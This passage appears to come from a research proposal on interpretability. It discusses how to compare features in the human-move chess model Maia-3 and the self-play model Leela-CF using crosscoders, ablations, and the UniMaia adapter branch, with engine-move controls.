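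Features can also look exclusive to one network because their strength varies with player rating. Suppose Maia-3 represents an attack half as strongly at a rating of 1100 as at 1900, while Leela-CF represents it equally strongly in both cases. One shared feature cannot fit both ratings, so the crosscoder might add a Maia-only feature that corrects the strength at low ratings. This could reflect something real about how people play, but it would be a change in the strength of an ordinary chess feature, not a separate piece of knowledge.

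### Human-specific knowledge without a separate feature

The comparison could also find no human-specific features even if Maia-3 has learned a great deal about people. The Maia-2 experiments suggest that this knowledge might lie in how the network uses ordinary chess features, such as one for a bishop's attack on the queen. If Leela-CF detects the attack too, the crosscoder will correctly classify that feature as shared, even if the two networks use it differently.

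To look for this, researchers should compare what shared features do in each network, for example by removing the attack feature from both and measuring the change in the probability of each legal move. Moves that save the queen should become much less likely in Leela-CF, but their probability might change much less in Maia-3 at 1100. Repeating the test on the engine-move control, set to a similar strength, would show whether any weak player produces the same pattern.

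To test whether a feature is exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken translate it to the other model with a linear map, amplify it in both and have a language model judge how similar the resulting behaviour is. If Maia-3 and Leela-CF shared a feature but used it differently, amplifying it would change their moves in different ways, and the feature would wrongly seem exclusive. For chess, researchers should therefore measure separately whether both networks have a feature and what it does in each.

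*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) offers some evidence about how well Leela's features can support predicting human moves. Siu and Istead froze a Leela network and added a second branch that uses a text description of the game and players to adjust Leela's activations at every layer. On the blitz games used to test Allie, Leela matched 41.3% of human moves alone and 55.5% with the branch, close to Allie's 56.4% in the same evaluation. The branch was trained on about 67 million moves, whereas Maia-2 was trained on 9.15 billion positions.

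Such efficient learning suggests that Leela already represents much of what is needed to predict people. But the branch has its own attention and processing in every layer, so it could have learned new features about players. Retraining only Leela's output layer is the better test of how much its existing features can predict.

UniMaia also lets researchers avoid matching two separate networks. The activations have the same coordinates whether the branch is on or off, so researchers can subtract one set from the other directly. This setup suits Kassem and colleagues' method, which they designed for small changes to an existing network. As a control, researchers could train a second branch on engine moves from the same positions. Siu and Istead's smaller training runs, on games from 2013, took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card, so training several copies of each branch would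 be practical.

Comparing the two branches would show what a self-play network has to add in order to predict people. A network trained on human games from the start, as Maia-3 was, might store the same knowledge differently.
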